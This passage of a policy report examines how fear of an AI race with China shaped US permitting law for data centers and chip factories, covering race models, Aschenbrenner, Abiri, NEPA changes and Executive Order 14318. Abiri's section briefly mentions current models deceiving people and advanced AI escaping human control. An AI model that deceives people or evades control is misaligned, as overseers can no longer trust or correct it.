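The evidence from 2020 applies only partly to an AI race. The main danger of delay in 2020 was that the virus would kill more people, not that a rival would gain lasting power over the United States. A leader who feared that China could use a short lead in AI to gain such power might accept risks that Trump's officials did not. The FDA's standard also added only weeks, at a point when companies were still collecting evidence that their vaccines worked, while a full environmental study and the lawsuits that follow can take years.

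The rules Warp Speed tested concerned product safety, and the program did relatively little new building. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw some expansions at vaccine factories, but these provide little evidence about zoning or NEPA. For infrastructure projects, however, Trump ordered agencies on 4 June 2020, three weeks after launching Warp Speed, to speed up work by using their emergency powers under NEPA and other environmental laws. He cited the economic damage from the pandemic. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021.

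Most of the vaccine program also ended with the emergency. It moved from research to buying and distributing doses after the first vaccines succeeded, and *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticizes the program for being too temporary to prepare for the next disease. The protection from lawsuits has outlasted the federal public health emergency, which ended in May 2023. HHS has extended the PREP Act declaration for COVID-19 products through the end of 2029.

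## How AI came to be seen as a race, and the first exemptions for chips and data centers

Unlike a virus, the rival companies and governments in an AI race can speed up when they see a competitor doing so. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described this problem in 2013, when few politicians were thinking about AI.

### Two models of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

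A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team's "enmity" toward the others, written *e*, determines how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, the highest capability a team can have. (A low μ means that cutting corners matters more than skill.) Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the benefit of each small cut is *s* × *e*/μ. The cost is 1/*n*, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins. Teams keep cutting until the benefit and the cost are equal, which happens when

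*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With μ at 1, two teams that are bitter enemies choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they have no reason to reduce safety.

Surprisingly, the danger grows when teams learn more about each other. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity. At that level, the second team could overtake it only by taking so much risk that winning would not be worth it. A leader 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy chooses a safety level of only 0.3, while one 0.6 ahead can choose 0.6. For two bitter enemies with μ at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. People who want the United States to build a longer lead over China can cite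 this result, since a longer lead leaves more room for caution, and so can people who want the two countries to trust each other more.

Permits differ from the precautions in this model, where a team that skimps on AI safety might lose its own prize. A company that skips a wetland study puts most of the risk on its neighbors.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that the length of the race can determine whether ignoring precautions is the winning strategy. In its model, developers earn a small benefit at each step and compete for a large prize at the end. Safe developers spend extra on precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe ones move faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. A third group starts out safe, and its members then copy their opponent's last move. The simulation included 100 developers who tended to imitate whoever was doing best.

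In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each step is worth 4. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize averages 100 per step, so speed matters much more than the income from each step. If it takes a million steps, the prize averages only 0.01 per step. At a 60% risk of disaster, unsafe developers took over in short races, while safe and copying developers did better in long ones.

For short races, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster and on how much faster unsafe developers are. Suppose they are 1.5 times as fast:

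- If the risk is below 33%, everyone does better by cutting corners, and the model gives no reason for regulation.
- If the risk is between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better by being safe, but unsafe developers still take over. An unsafe developer who faces a safe one wins the whole prize, so caution is costly unless the others are cautious too.
- If the risk is above 78%, developers choose safety without any rule.

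Regulation therefore helps only in the middle range, and its form also matters. In the model, an unsafe developer who gets caught loses only that step's benefit, which is a small penalty when the prize is large and close.

Both models suggest that believing a race will be short could be enough to make people drop precautions, even if the race turns out to be long or to have no finish line. But the models are simplified and are not evidence of what governments will do. Han and colleagues built theirs partly because there was no good data on AI races.

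### A worked example

The same reasoning can apply to a permit. Suppose that a government is deciding whether to drop the environmental review for a group of data centers, and that its leader drops the review whenever

chance that the review loses the race × stakes > expected harm from dropping the review

The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Chance that the review loses the race | Stakes | Expected loss from delay | Expected harm from dropping the review | Choice |
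|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Keep the review |
| A decisive prize | 1% | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $200 million | Drop it |
| A decisive prize, with ten times the harm | 1% | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $2 billion | Drop it |
| A decisive prize, but delay is unlikely to matter | 0.01% | $10 trillion | $1 billion | $200 million | Drop it |
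| A decisive prize, but the grid takes longer than the review | 0% | $10 trillion | $0 | $200 million | Keep the review |

With $10 trillion at stake and $200 million of harm, the leader would keep the review only if the chance that the review would lose them the race were below one in 50,000. Nobody can estimate the outcome of a technological race that precisely. A leader who believes the prize is decisive will therefore skip the review almost regardless of what it might find, and better evidence from opponents about wetlands or noise will not change that decision.

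The last row is different because something other than the review delays the project. If the review takes two years, the grid connection takes five, and both run at the same time, dropping the review saves no time. This situation may be common. The Biden White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) put the median wait for a grid connection at five years for projects in 2023, though that figure probably describes new power plants better than data centers. The assessment also listed NEPA reviews and state and local permits as causes of delay.

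A developer can sometimes avoid the grid by generating its own power. Elon Musk's company xAI rented portable gas generators for its Memphis data center because the wait for grid power was too long, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. The electricity cost far more than power from a large plant, but xAI got it sooner. Once a company has its own generators, an air permit may become the longest remaining delay, and the industry may then want to remove a rule it did not mind while the grid was slower.

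The example leaves out any danger from the AI itself. If building faster raised the chance of a $10 trillion AI disaster by one percentage point, the expected harm would rise by $100 billion and the two sides would be almost equal. The choice would then depend on how dangerous the leader thought advanced AI was, and the damage to the wetlands would hardly affect it.

### How the belief spread

Governments were talking about leadership in AI well before ChatGPT. In July 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. That September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

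In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the idea of a race came to dominate AI policy from 2022, and he quotes politicians from both American parties. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" on AI. A few months later Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race".

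AI companies encouraged this belief. In March 2025 OpenAI told the Trump administration that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Anthropic warned that American developers might have to move abroad if they could not get enough energy. Both companies would benefit from faster construction, so their warnings are weak evidence of how close the race was, though they may have believed what they said. Chinese leaders used similar language. In 2018 Xi Jinping had called for China to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. Abiri cautions that Beijing's intentions are harder to establish than Washington's, because outsiders must mostly infer them from official speeches and successive drafts of rules.

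### Aschenbrenner's case for building quickly

Most of these people were talking about AI in general. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea of a race directly to power plants and permits in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

Aschenbrenner projected that if the computing power used to train AI kept growing at its recent rate, the largest cluster of AI chips would need about one gigawatt of electricity in 2026, ten in 2028 and 100 in 2030. One hundred gigawatts is more than a fifth of US electricity production. He thought electricity would be a tighter limit than chips.

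He also thought the United States could supply it from natural gas. By his estimate, a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year. The power plants would cost roughly $100 billion, and builders could finish an efficient one in about two years. He concluded that the barriers were "entirely self-made". He blamed climate commitments, permits, utility regulation, FERC's transmission rules, and NEPA, which he said could stretch a project from a few years to a decade or more. His remedies included exemptions from NEPA, federal control over transmission permits, and federal powers to override utility regulation and open up land.

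He argued for urgency partly because of where the data centers would go. Middle Eastern governments were offering AI companies plentiful power, and he feared that one of them might seize a data center on its territory or let China steal the AI inside it. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium mines abroad, but he compared putting data centers abroad to storing nuclear weapons there. If he is right, legal obstacles in the United States might move construction to less trustworthy countries without slowing it.

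Some of the barriers are not self-made. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that building enough turbines would be harder than drilling for the gas. Dubach checks Aschenbrenner's predictions in a blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. He credits Aschenbrenner with seeing early that power would be the main constraint, but reports that the wait for large gas turbines reached six years. An exemption from NEPA would not shorten that wait. Some obstacles were also voluntary rather than legal, since the climate commitments Aschenbrenner criticized included promises that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had made.

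### Abiri's three objections

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up oversight to win the AI race. He accepts for the sake of argument that national security should decide whether to adopt this policy, but says it makes sense only if three assumptions are true. In the worked example, these assumptions correspond to the size of the stakes, the chance that keeping the rules would lose the race, and the harm from dropping the rules.

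The first assumption is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Its defenders point to the cost of data centers, American limits on chip exports and the difficulty of switching between AI products. Abiri replies that leads in AI have been short. On a public ranking where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Researchers change jobs, companies publish their models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched a leading OpenAI model using chips that American export rules had restricted.

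Abiri concedes that a sacrifice might be rational if even one year of superiority were decisive. Many people who believe in an AI race think something close to this. If AI can speed up AI research, or start the industrial explosion described earlier, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Abiri's figures also stop in early 2025 and compare only released models, some on tests where the top scores were already near the maximum.

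The first objection is harder to apply to physical construction. A rival can copy a published model in minutes but cannot copy a power plant, so a lead in data centers might last longer than a lead in software. Abiri's evidence is also a problem for people who want to build faster. If ten times the computing capacity did not keep American models far ahead, it is unclear how much a few more data centers would have helped.

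The second assumption is that safety rules slow development enough to matter. Abiri calls it the "low drag" assumption, although it holds that the drag is high. He responds that good rules can speed up development by telling companies what to expect. A British program that let financial companies test products under supervision reduced the time to authorization by 40%. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let it charge fees and the agency worked to fixed timetables. He also argues that China does have rules, and notes that regulators there delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

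The Baidu example weakens Abiri's own case, because it shows that a safety review can cause a delay of half a year, which is a long time in a field where he says leads disappear within months. Abiri admits that badly designed rules cause real delay, and says that one American banking law raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. A defender of the Regulation Sacrifice could reply that NEPA is one of those badly designed rules. But the FDA example suggests that Congress could instead give permitting agencies more staff and fixed deadlines and leave the standards as they are.

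The third assumption is that being first makes a country safer overall. Abiri argues that weak oversight would help hostile governments spread disinformation, help terrorists design biological weapons, and eventually leave nobody in control of very advanced AI. He then answers three arguments for speed:

- Supporters say democracies should build advanced AI first so that it reflects their values. Abiri answers that authoritarian governments could steal or copy a poorly protected system soon afterwards.
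- Safety researchers need access to the most advanced systems to learn how they fail. Abiri answers that researchers already have such access and still cannot prevent deception in current models. He adds that rules can leave room for research, as biologists showed in 1975 when they agreed on safety levels for experiments with recombinant DNA.
- Early leaders may keep their advantages while their safety discoveries spread to everyone, including rivals who did nothing to earn them. Abiri answers that countries which adopted rules early for chemical weapons and biotechnology gained from doing so.

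The first answer is the most convincing, but it is an argument for better security at AI companies. The second is weaker, because researchers who have not solved a problem may need more access, or more time with better systems. The third relies on historical comparisons that Abiri describes only briefly, and few governments expected chemical weapons to give them a decisive and lasting advantage.

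Abiri writes about oversight of AI models, such as testing and disclosure, and hardly mentions construction. A government could exempt data centers from NEPA and still require strict tests before a company releases a model. His third objection applies to permits only if slower building also makes AI safer, which is uncertain. His work is a good reason to doubt that winning a race justifies dropping every rule, but it is a weaker defense of environmental review.

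### The first changes in the law

President Biden signed the first two laws that loosened permitting in this period, both with Republican support, and then issued an executive order on AI data centers in his last week in office.

Congress changed NEPA in 2023 as part of the debt-ceiling law, which Biden signed on 3 June, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The changes had little to do with AI, and the debate was mostly about energy projects. Heatmap reported that NEPA studies were originally meant to be a few pages long and had grown to thousands. Besides the deadlines described earlier, Congress set a limit of 75 pages for an environmental assessment and 150 for an impact statement, or 300 for an unusually complex project. These limits exclude appendices, which can still be any length. A developer can now draft its own study under the agency's supervision, and can ask a court to set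 a schedule if the agency misses a deadline. An agency can also adopt another agency's categorical exclusions.

The narrower definition of a "major federal action" was probably the most useful change for data centers. A private project with little federal money or involvement no longer needs a NEPA study. These changes now help AI companies, though Congress did not make them for that purpose.

Chip factories got a targeted exemption the following year. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had set aside $39 billion to subsidize them, mainly because the United States depended on Taiwan for the most advanced chips. Accepting a subsidy could require a NEPA study that a factory would not otherwise have needed, which could delay the construction that the program was meant to speed up.

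Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, and Ted Cruz wrote a bill to solve this, and the Senate passed it without objection in December 2023. Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act on 2 October 2024. It exempted a subsidized factory from NEPA in any of three cases:

- construction began by the end of 2024
- the federal help consisted only of loans or loan guarantees
- the subsidy covered no more than 10% of the cost

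Environmental groups objected because chip factories use a lot of water and hazardous chemicals. The factories still needed air and water permits and still had to follow state law. Micron, a memory chip maker, had to wait for a full environmental study under New York law before building its planned factories near Syracuse.

This exemption is better evidence of race pressure than the 2023 changes, since competition with China was one of the main arguments for subsidizing chips. But Congress gave up very little, because it removed a study that its own subsidy had triggered and left every pollution limit in place. The first of the three routes to exemption also closed after three months, although the factories that used it remain exempt.

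At the same time, courts were weakening NEPA for reasons unrelated to the AI race. In November 2024 a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled on a case about tourist flights over national parks. It found that the White House's general NEPA rules, which agencies had followed for decades, did not have the force of law.

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites where private companies could lease federal land for very large AI data centers. Builders were to start work by the beginning of 2026 and have the sites fully running by the end of 2027. The order described domestic AI infrastructure as a matter of national security.

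The order also required developers to supply enough new clean power to match what their data centers used, and to pay for the grid upgrades so that other customers' bills did not rise. They had to meet labor standards and protect their AI models from theft. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors faster construction, called the clean-power condition one of the order's two big gaps. The order allowed gas plants that captured their carbon emissions, but Fist thought nobody could build those in time.

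Fist's other objection was about NEPA. Federal land lets a developer avoid many state and local permits, but leasing it requires a NEPA review. The order directed agencies to speed up those reviews, partly by studying the effects of such data centers as a group and by looking for categorical exclusions. Biden had no power to waive NEPA itself. Anthropic later proposed a similar combination of federal sites and faster reviews, and said that one purpose of using federal land was to avoid state and local zoning.

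Biden's order gave AI developers a new way to bypass local governments but kept environmental conditions. A leader who expected to lose the race within a year or two would probably have dropped those conditions. IFP, Fist's institute, argued that the United States could still lose the next generation of AI data centers to the Middle East or China, where the state-owned Bank of China had promised $140 billion for AI. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any company had built a data center under it.

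## The 2025 executive orders on data-center permitting

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and signed several orders on energy and permitting the same day. On 23 July he signed Executive Order 14318, which deals specifically with data centers and revoked Biden's order. The White House released an AI strategy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", that day, according to DLA Piper's *New White House AI Action Plan and EO* (2025).

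The changes that most weakened environmental review in 2025 came from the January orders and a Supreme Court case about a railway, and none of them depended on AI. Some of the evidence is still consistent with the view that fear of losing to China began to weaken permitting law that year.

### The energy emergency

In Executive Order 14156, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), Trump claimed that the country's inadequate energy supply threatened its security. He mentioned "hostile foreign actors" and the power needed for "the next generation of technology", but he wrote more about high prices, refining, pipelines, and state policies he disliked in the Northeast and on the West Coast. He told agencies to use any lawful emergency power to speed up energy projects. Agencies that thought they needed federal eminent domain or the Defense Production Act were to send him recommendations.

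The order covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals. Wind and solar power are missing from the list.

The Department of the Interior (2025), which manages much of the government's land, announced its emergency procedures on 23 April. It would finish an environmental assessment in about 14 days instead of up to a year, and an environmental impact statement in about 28 days instead of two years. For endangered species, an Interior bureau could notify the Fish and Wildlife Service that it was using emergency procedures and then go ahead. Tribes and state preservation officers would get seven days to comment on damage to historic sites. Interior adopted the procedures without asking for public comment, according to Harvard Law School's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

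Interior called its shortened NEPA process "alternative arrangements", the term the Bush White House had used for the Navy's sonar exercises. In the sonar case, an appeals court doubted that a foreseeable event could count as an emergency, and an energy shortage that develops over years would raise the same doubt.

The promise of 28 days "at most" was also too broad. The Department of the Interior (2025) explained in its FAQ that the procedures shorten only its own work under NEPA and the laws on endangered species and historic sites. A project still needs its other federal, state and local permits. Twenty-eight days is realistic mainly for projects that involve no other federal agency.

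A data center does not count as an energy resource, so these procedures do not cover the building itself. They could cover a gas well or a pipeline on federal land that supplies it. In January 2026, the White House (2026) extended the emergency for another year.

### The withdrawal of the common NEPA rules

NEPA is a short law. From 1978 agencies followed detailed regulations that CEQ, the White House's NEPA office, wrote on President Carter's instructions. Trump revoked those instructions on his first day and gave CEQ 30 days to propose withdrawing the regulations.

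CEQ published the withdrawal on 25 February 2025 as an interim final rule, which an agency issues before it has considered public comments. The rule took effect on 11 April, 15 days after the comment period closed. CEQ received about 108,000 comments, including about 90,000 form letters, and did not change the rule. In the final version, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), CEQ argued that it had no power to bind other agencies without Carter's order. A D.C. Circuit panel had reached a similar conclusion in the 2024 case about tourist flights.

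Agencies must still study environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act, and meet the deadlines and page limits that Congress added in 2023, even though the Council on Environmental Quality has withdrawn its government-wide rules. Each agency now writes its own procedures. The Energy, Interior and Defense Departments, the Army Corps of Engineers and several others issued new ones on or within days of 30 June 2025, about three weeks before Trump signed the data-center order. Opponents who challenge a study now have fewer detailed rules to accuse an agency of breaking, and the rules differ between agencies.

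CEQ's chairman, Katherine Scarlett, announced that "NEPA's regulatory reign of terror has ended" in *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026). She promised jobs, growth and "energy dominance". The announcement does not mention AI or China.

### The Seven County ruling

The Supreme Court weakened NEPA further on 29 May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, had studied the line's own effects. The D.C. Circuit held that the board should also have considered the effects of more oil drilling at one end and more refining at the other. The justices reversed that decision 8–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*).

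Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and content of an impact statement. The Court also held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that it does not regulate. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard or created a new one. Either way, an opponent must now show much more than that an agency could have studied something further.

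Suppose the Army Corps is deciding on a wetland permit for a data center, and another company plans to build a gas plant a few miles away to power it. After Seven County, the Corps can more easily leave the gas plant's pollution out of its study. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the Court also recognized that a judge who sends a faulty study back for correction does not always have to cancel the permit. BAAJA would later make keeping the permit the usual outcome.

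The ruling was not a response to an AI race. The dispute was about oil, and the justices heard the case on 10 December 2024, before Trump returned to office. The three liberal justices also agreed with the result, in a separate opinion.

Congress also let developers pay for faster NEPA reviews in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025. If a developer pays 125% of the expected cost of a study, the agency must finish an assessment in 180 days or an impact statement in one year, according to POWER's *Permitting the AI Boom*. Those deadlines are half the ordinary ones, and the owner of a billion-dollar data center can certainly afford the fee.

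### Order 14318, clause by clause

NEPA was therefore already much weaker when Trump signed Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). He wrote that his plans would "vault the United States further into the lead" in critical technologies, but he named no rival country. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House promised that the United States would "outpace global competitors".

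The order covers "Qualifying Projects". A data center or a related project qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions:

- The sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

These thresholds exclude very little. The order defines a data center as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, so every data center that fits the definition also meets the second condition. The other conditions matter mainly for related projects, which include power lines, gas pipelines, and factories for chips and network switches. The order's list of power sources covers gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable" plants, whose output operators can raise when needed, and again leaves out wind and solar.

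The remaining clauses differ a great deal in legal force:

| Clause | What Trump ordered | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Financial support | Commerce starts a program of loans, grants and tax incentives | Asks an agency to act, within the money and powers Congress has provided |
| Biden's order | Revoked | Ends the earlier policy at once but changes no statute |
| Categorical exclusions | Agencies list existing ones within 10 days and create new ones | Speeds procedure once an agency has a suitable exclusion |
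| Federal funding | Agencies presume that aid below half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA | Interprets existing law, and comes closest to changing it |
| FAST-41 | The Permitting Council can add projects to its public timetables | Speeds procedure |
| Air, water and waste rules | EPA writes or amends regulations | Asks an agency to act, and the law changes only if EPA completes a rule |
| Polluted sites | EPA identifies old industrial land and issues guidance within 180 days | Asks an agency to act |
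| Endangered species | Agencies consult once on common construction work for the next ten years | Speeds procedure at federal sites |
| Wetlands | The Army considers whether data centers need their own general permit | Asks an agency to study the question |
| Federal land | Interior, Energy and Defense offer sites | Uses powers that existing leasing laws already gave them |

In 2023 Congress decided that federal aid does not trigger NEPA if the agency has too little control over how the recipient uses it. The funding clause in Trump's order adds a numerical threshold to that test. If a company receives a $4 billion grant toward a $10 billion project, for example, agencies should presume that no NEPA study is necessary. In 2024 Congress had exempted chip factories whose subsidy covered no more than 10% of the cost. The order covers chip factories too, so it encourages agencies to exempt factories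 with far larger subsidies. But this is only a presumption, and a court could still find that a large grant gives an agency enough control over a project to trigger NEPA.

A categorical exclusion can also cover only actions that normally have no significant environmental effect, so an agency could defend one for a short power line more easily than one for a data center with its own gas plant. Trump tried to make exclusions easier to defend by telling agencies to rely on "any sufficient basis" they chose, which leaves the quality of the evidence largely up to them.

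The clause on air and water rules has the broadest scope because it applies to private as well as federal land. It is also the slowest to take effect, because EPA generally has to propose a rule, take comments and then defend the rule in court.

Trump told agencies to carry out the whole order "consistent with applicable law". He was not claiming a power to ignore Congress, so the order does not fall into the category where Justice Jackson's steel seizure opinion considered presidential power weakest. The order also gives nobody a right to sue over it, so if an agency missed the ten-day deadline, a developer could complain to the White House but could not take the complaint to court.

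### How many data centers need federal review

No one seems to have published a count of how often private data centers need a NEPA review, but the available evidence suggests that many do not.

The hypothetical developer planning a 500-megawatt data center on private farmland easily meets the order's thresholds. But the order doesn't remove the need for a county rezoning vote or shorten the wait for a grid connection, and the state will keep applying the current air rules until EPA changes them. The order might help if the developer has to fill a wetland or asks for a federal loan.

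Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its environmental agency, Virginia DEQ, publishes a list of their air permits. Many are minor-source permits, which the state issues to facilities below the federal size limits. State permits do not trigger NEPA. The list does not show how many of these data centers also needed a federal wetland permit.

QTS, a data-center company owned by the investment firm Blackstone, plans a 16-building campus near Richmond, Virginia, and had four buildings running by early 2026. In the Federal Permitting Dashboard's *FAST-41 Postings by Agencies for QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5*, QTS described an expansion that needs an individual permit from the Army Corps because it would damage 4.48 acres of forested wetland. By the same account, two other planned buildings would not touch any federally protected water, though QTS is inconsistent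 about which buildings need the permit. The Corps had used a quicker general permit for an earlier part of the campus, which involved about 1.6 acres of permanent wetland damage.

Federal review on this campus depended on where the wetlands were, not on the size of the computers. One campus cannot establish a national pattern, and larger projects may fall under federal law more often because they cover more land and their gas plants may need new interstate pipelines.

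Projects on federal land are always subject to NEPA. If the Bureau of Land Management's plan for an area does not allow a data center, the bureau may have to amend the plan first, which requires a separate NEPA study and public participation, according to Mondaq. The stay that opponents won in 2026 concerned a project of this kind near Boulder City.

### What agencies did with the order

Federal agencies moved fastest on making land available. On 24 July 2025, one day after Trump signed the order, the Energy Department announced four sites for data centers. It had almost certainly begun choosing them earlier, since Biden's order had already told it to find sites. It later asked companies for proposals at Idaho National Laboratory, Savannah River and Oak Ridge. In October the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases.

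EPA issued its guidance on reusing polluted land in January 2026, roughly when it was due. In May, almost ten months after the order, it proposed letting builders break ground before they have an air permit. CEQ published guidance in April encouraging agencies to look for a categorical exclusion before starting a longer study.

Most of what agencies had completed was either general or voluntary. The new NEPA procedures apply to mines and highways as well as data centers, and companies can decline an offer of land on an air base. The measures aimed specifically at data centers were mainly offers, guidance and proposals.

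Officials can also change the speed of permitting without changing a rule. In E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, Alex Herrgott, who led the Permitting Council during Trump's first term, described a "build-baby-build" mentality in which "Nobody wants to be on the hook for slowing down a project". Such pressure might weaken a review more than the order did. It would be very hard to measure, because a biologist who decides not to ask for another survey leaves no public record of that decision.

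### The first data centers in FAST-41

The QTS expansion became the first data center in FAST-41 on 2 April 2026, more than eight months after the order. FAST-41 is open only to projects that already need a NEPA review, according to Grist. A "transparency" project gets a public page with its permits and dates. A "covered" project, such as the QTS expansion, also gets a coordinator and a timetable that federal agencies must follow. The law that created the program states that it does not "predetermine the outcome" of any federal decision, as quoted by Perkins Coie.

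QTS applied to the Corps in February 2026. In late October, the Federal Permitting Dashboard's *QTS Richmond Campus 5 (RIC 5) Data Center 5 (DC5)* (2026) listed two of four federal reviews as complete and the others as expected by 11 June 2027. If that date holds, the federal process will have taken about 16 months.

Yet QTS expects construction to begin only by January 2028, according to the Permitting Council (2026). That is about seven months after the permits are due and two and a half years after Trump signed the order. QTS may have allowed extra time, or something else may take longer than the permits. If something else does take longer, a faster review would not make construction start sooner.

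In June 2026 the council added a much larger project in Ohio, a planned 10-gigawatt data center complex with its own gas generation. The developer is SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The campus will combine private land with the Energy Department's former uranium plant near Piketon, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). The Atomic Energy Commission chose the plant's site in 1952, and the government can now offer it to an AI company without taking anyone's farm.

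The Permitting Council claims that projects in FAST-41 reach a final decision nearly 18 months faster than comparable projects outside it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026). The council's *Annual Report to Congress FY2024* (2025) found a smaller saving. Seven projects took an average of 2.8 years from the start of an impact statement to the decision, about ten months less than the benchmark of 3.6 years. In February 2026 the council's director, Emily Domenech, claimed that handling the parts of a project together saved 25% of the time.

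Outside assessments are less favorable. ACORE, a renewable-energy trade group, calculated in its *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee* that FAST-41 impact statements took about four years on average as of June 2024. The average for all projects between 2010 and 2018 was 4.5 years, and 32% of the FAST-41 projects exceeded that average. Stepovich (2024), in a law review article on the council's 2020 report, concluded that the program speeds up NEPA reviews less than it appears to.

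Even a real difference in averages would not prove that the program caused it. Companies choose whether to apply, and those that do may have more money, better lawyers and more complete applications, so they might have finished early anyway. An average of the projects that reached a decision in one year also leaves out projects that are stuck or abandoned, and the council starts counting only when the agency announces the study. FAST-41 probably saves some time by making agencies work in parallel, but 18 months is best treated as the council's own estimate.

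The council, which began with no power to override state laws, has also been extending this coordination to the states. By late October 2026 it had signed agreements with 11 of them, most recently Montana. Opponents of a proposed data center near Broadview, which would need more than 1,700 megawatts, feared that Montana's agreement would help push the project through. Governor Greg Gianforte replied, "We're not removing any requirements" (KTVQ, *Montana joins federal fast-track permitting program*), and the state's environmental agency said it would keep to the timelines in state law.

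The agreement may not even speed up permitting. Adrian Van Rythoven, a geologist at Montana Tech, told Grist that without enough scientists and lawyers to process applications, the program would be "transparently slow". Others worry that politicians will choose which projects get attention. Both outcomes are possible because a public timetable can put pressure on an agency without giving it more staff.

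### Race pressure and older motives

Some officials did connect permits with a race. The AI Action Plan argued that American permitting rules "make it almost impossible to build this infrastructure" at the necessary speed, as quoted by the law firm Mitchell Williams. It recommended the same data-center exclusions and wider use of FAST-41 that appear in the order, according to Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025). In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process* (2026), Domenech argued that "we simply are never going to beat China" unless Congress limited who could sue and how long lawsuits lasted.

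But Trump wanted to cut environmental review long before AI became a reason to do it. In August 2017 he ordered CEQ to look for changes to its NEPA regulations, and in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, it issued a broad revision. Biden's CEQ restored parts of the old rules in 2022 and revised them again in 2024. The 2025 withdrawal continued this dispute between the parties.

Trump's treatment of wind power is even harder to explain as a response to race pressure. On his first day back in office, he ordered agencies to stop approving permits for wind projects. A group of states sued, and Patti Saris, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled the order illegal in December 2025, according to Heatmap's *Trump’s Executive Order Banning Wind Ruled Illegal*. E&E News judged that the administration's efforts to block wind were its most consequential moves on federal energy projects. Those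 efforts also stalled talks in Congress on a permitting law for more than two months. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic negotiator, was still complaining about the administration's renewable energy policies in September 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026).

Because data centers run day and night, it is fair to prefer gas or nuclear plants, whose power does not depend on the weather. But that preference is a poor reason to stop wind farms that private companies want to build, especially when the wait for large gas turbines has reached six years. Meta, which builds some of the largest AI data centers, had a deal with the power company NextEra for 2.5 gigawatts of clean energy. A president whose main fear was losing to China for lack of electricity would probably have let wind farms go ahead along with gas and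 nuclear plants.

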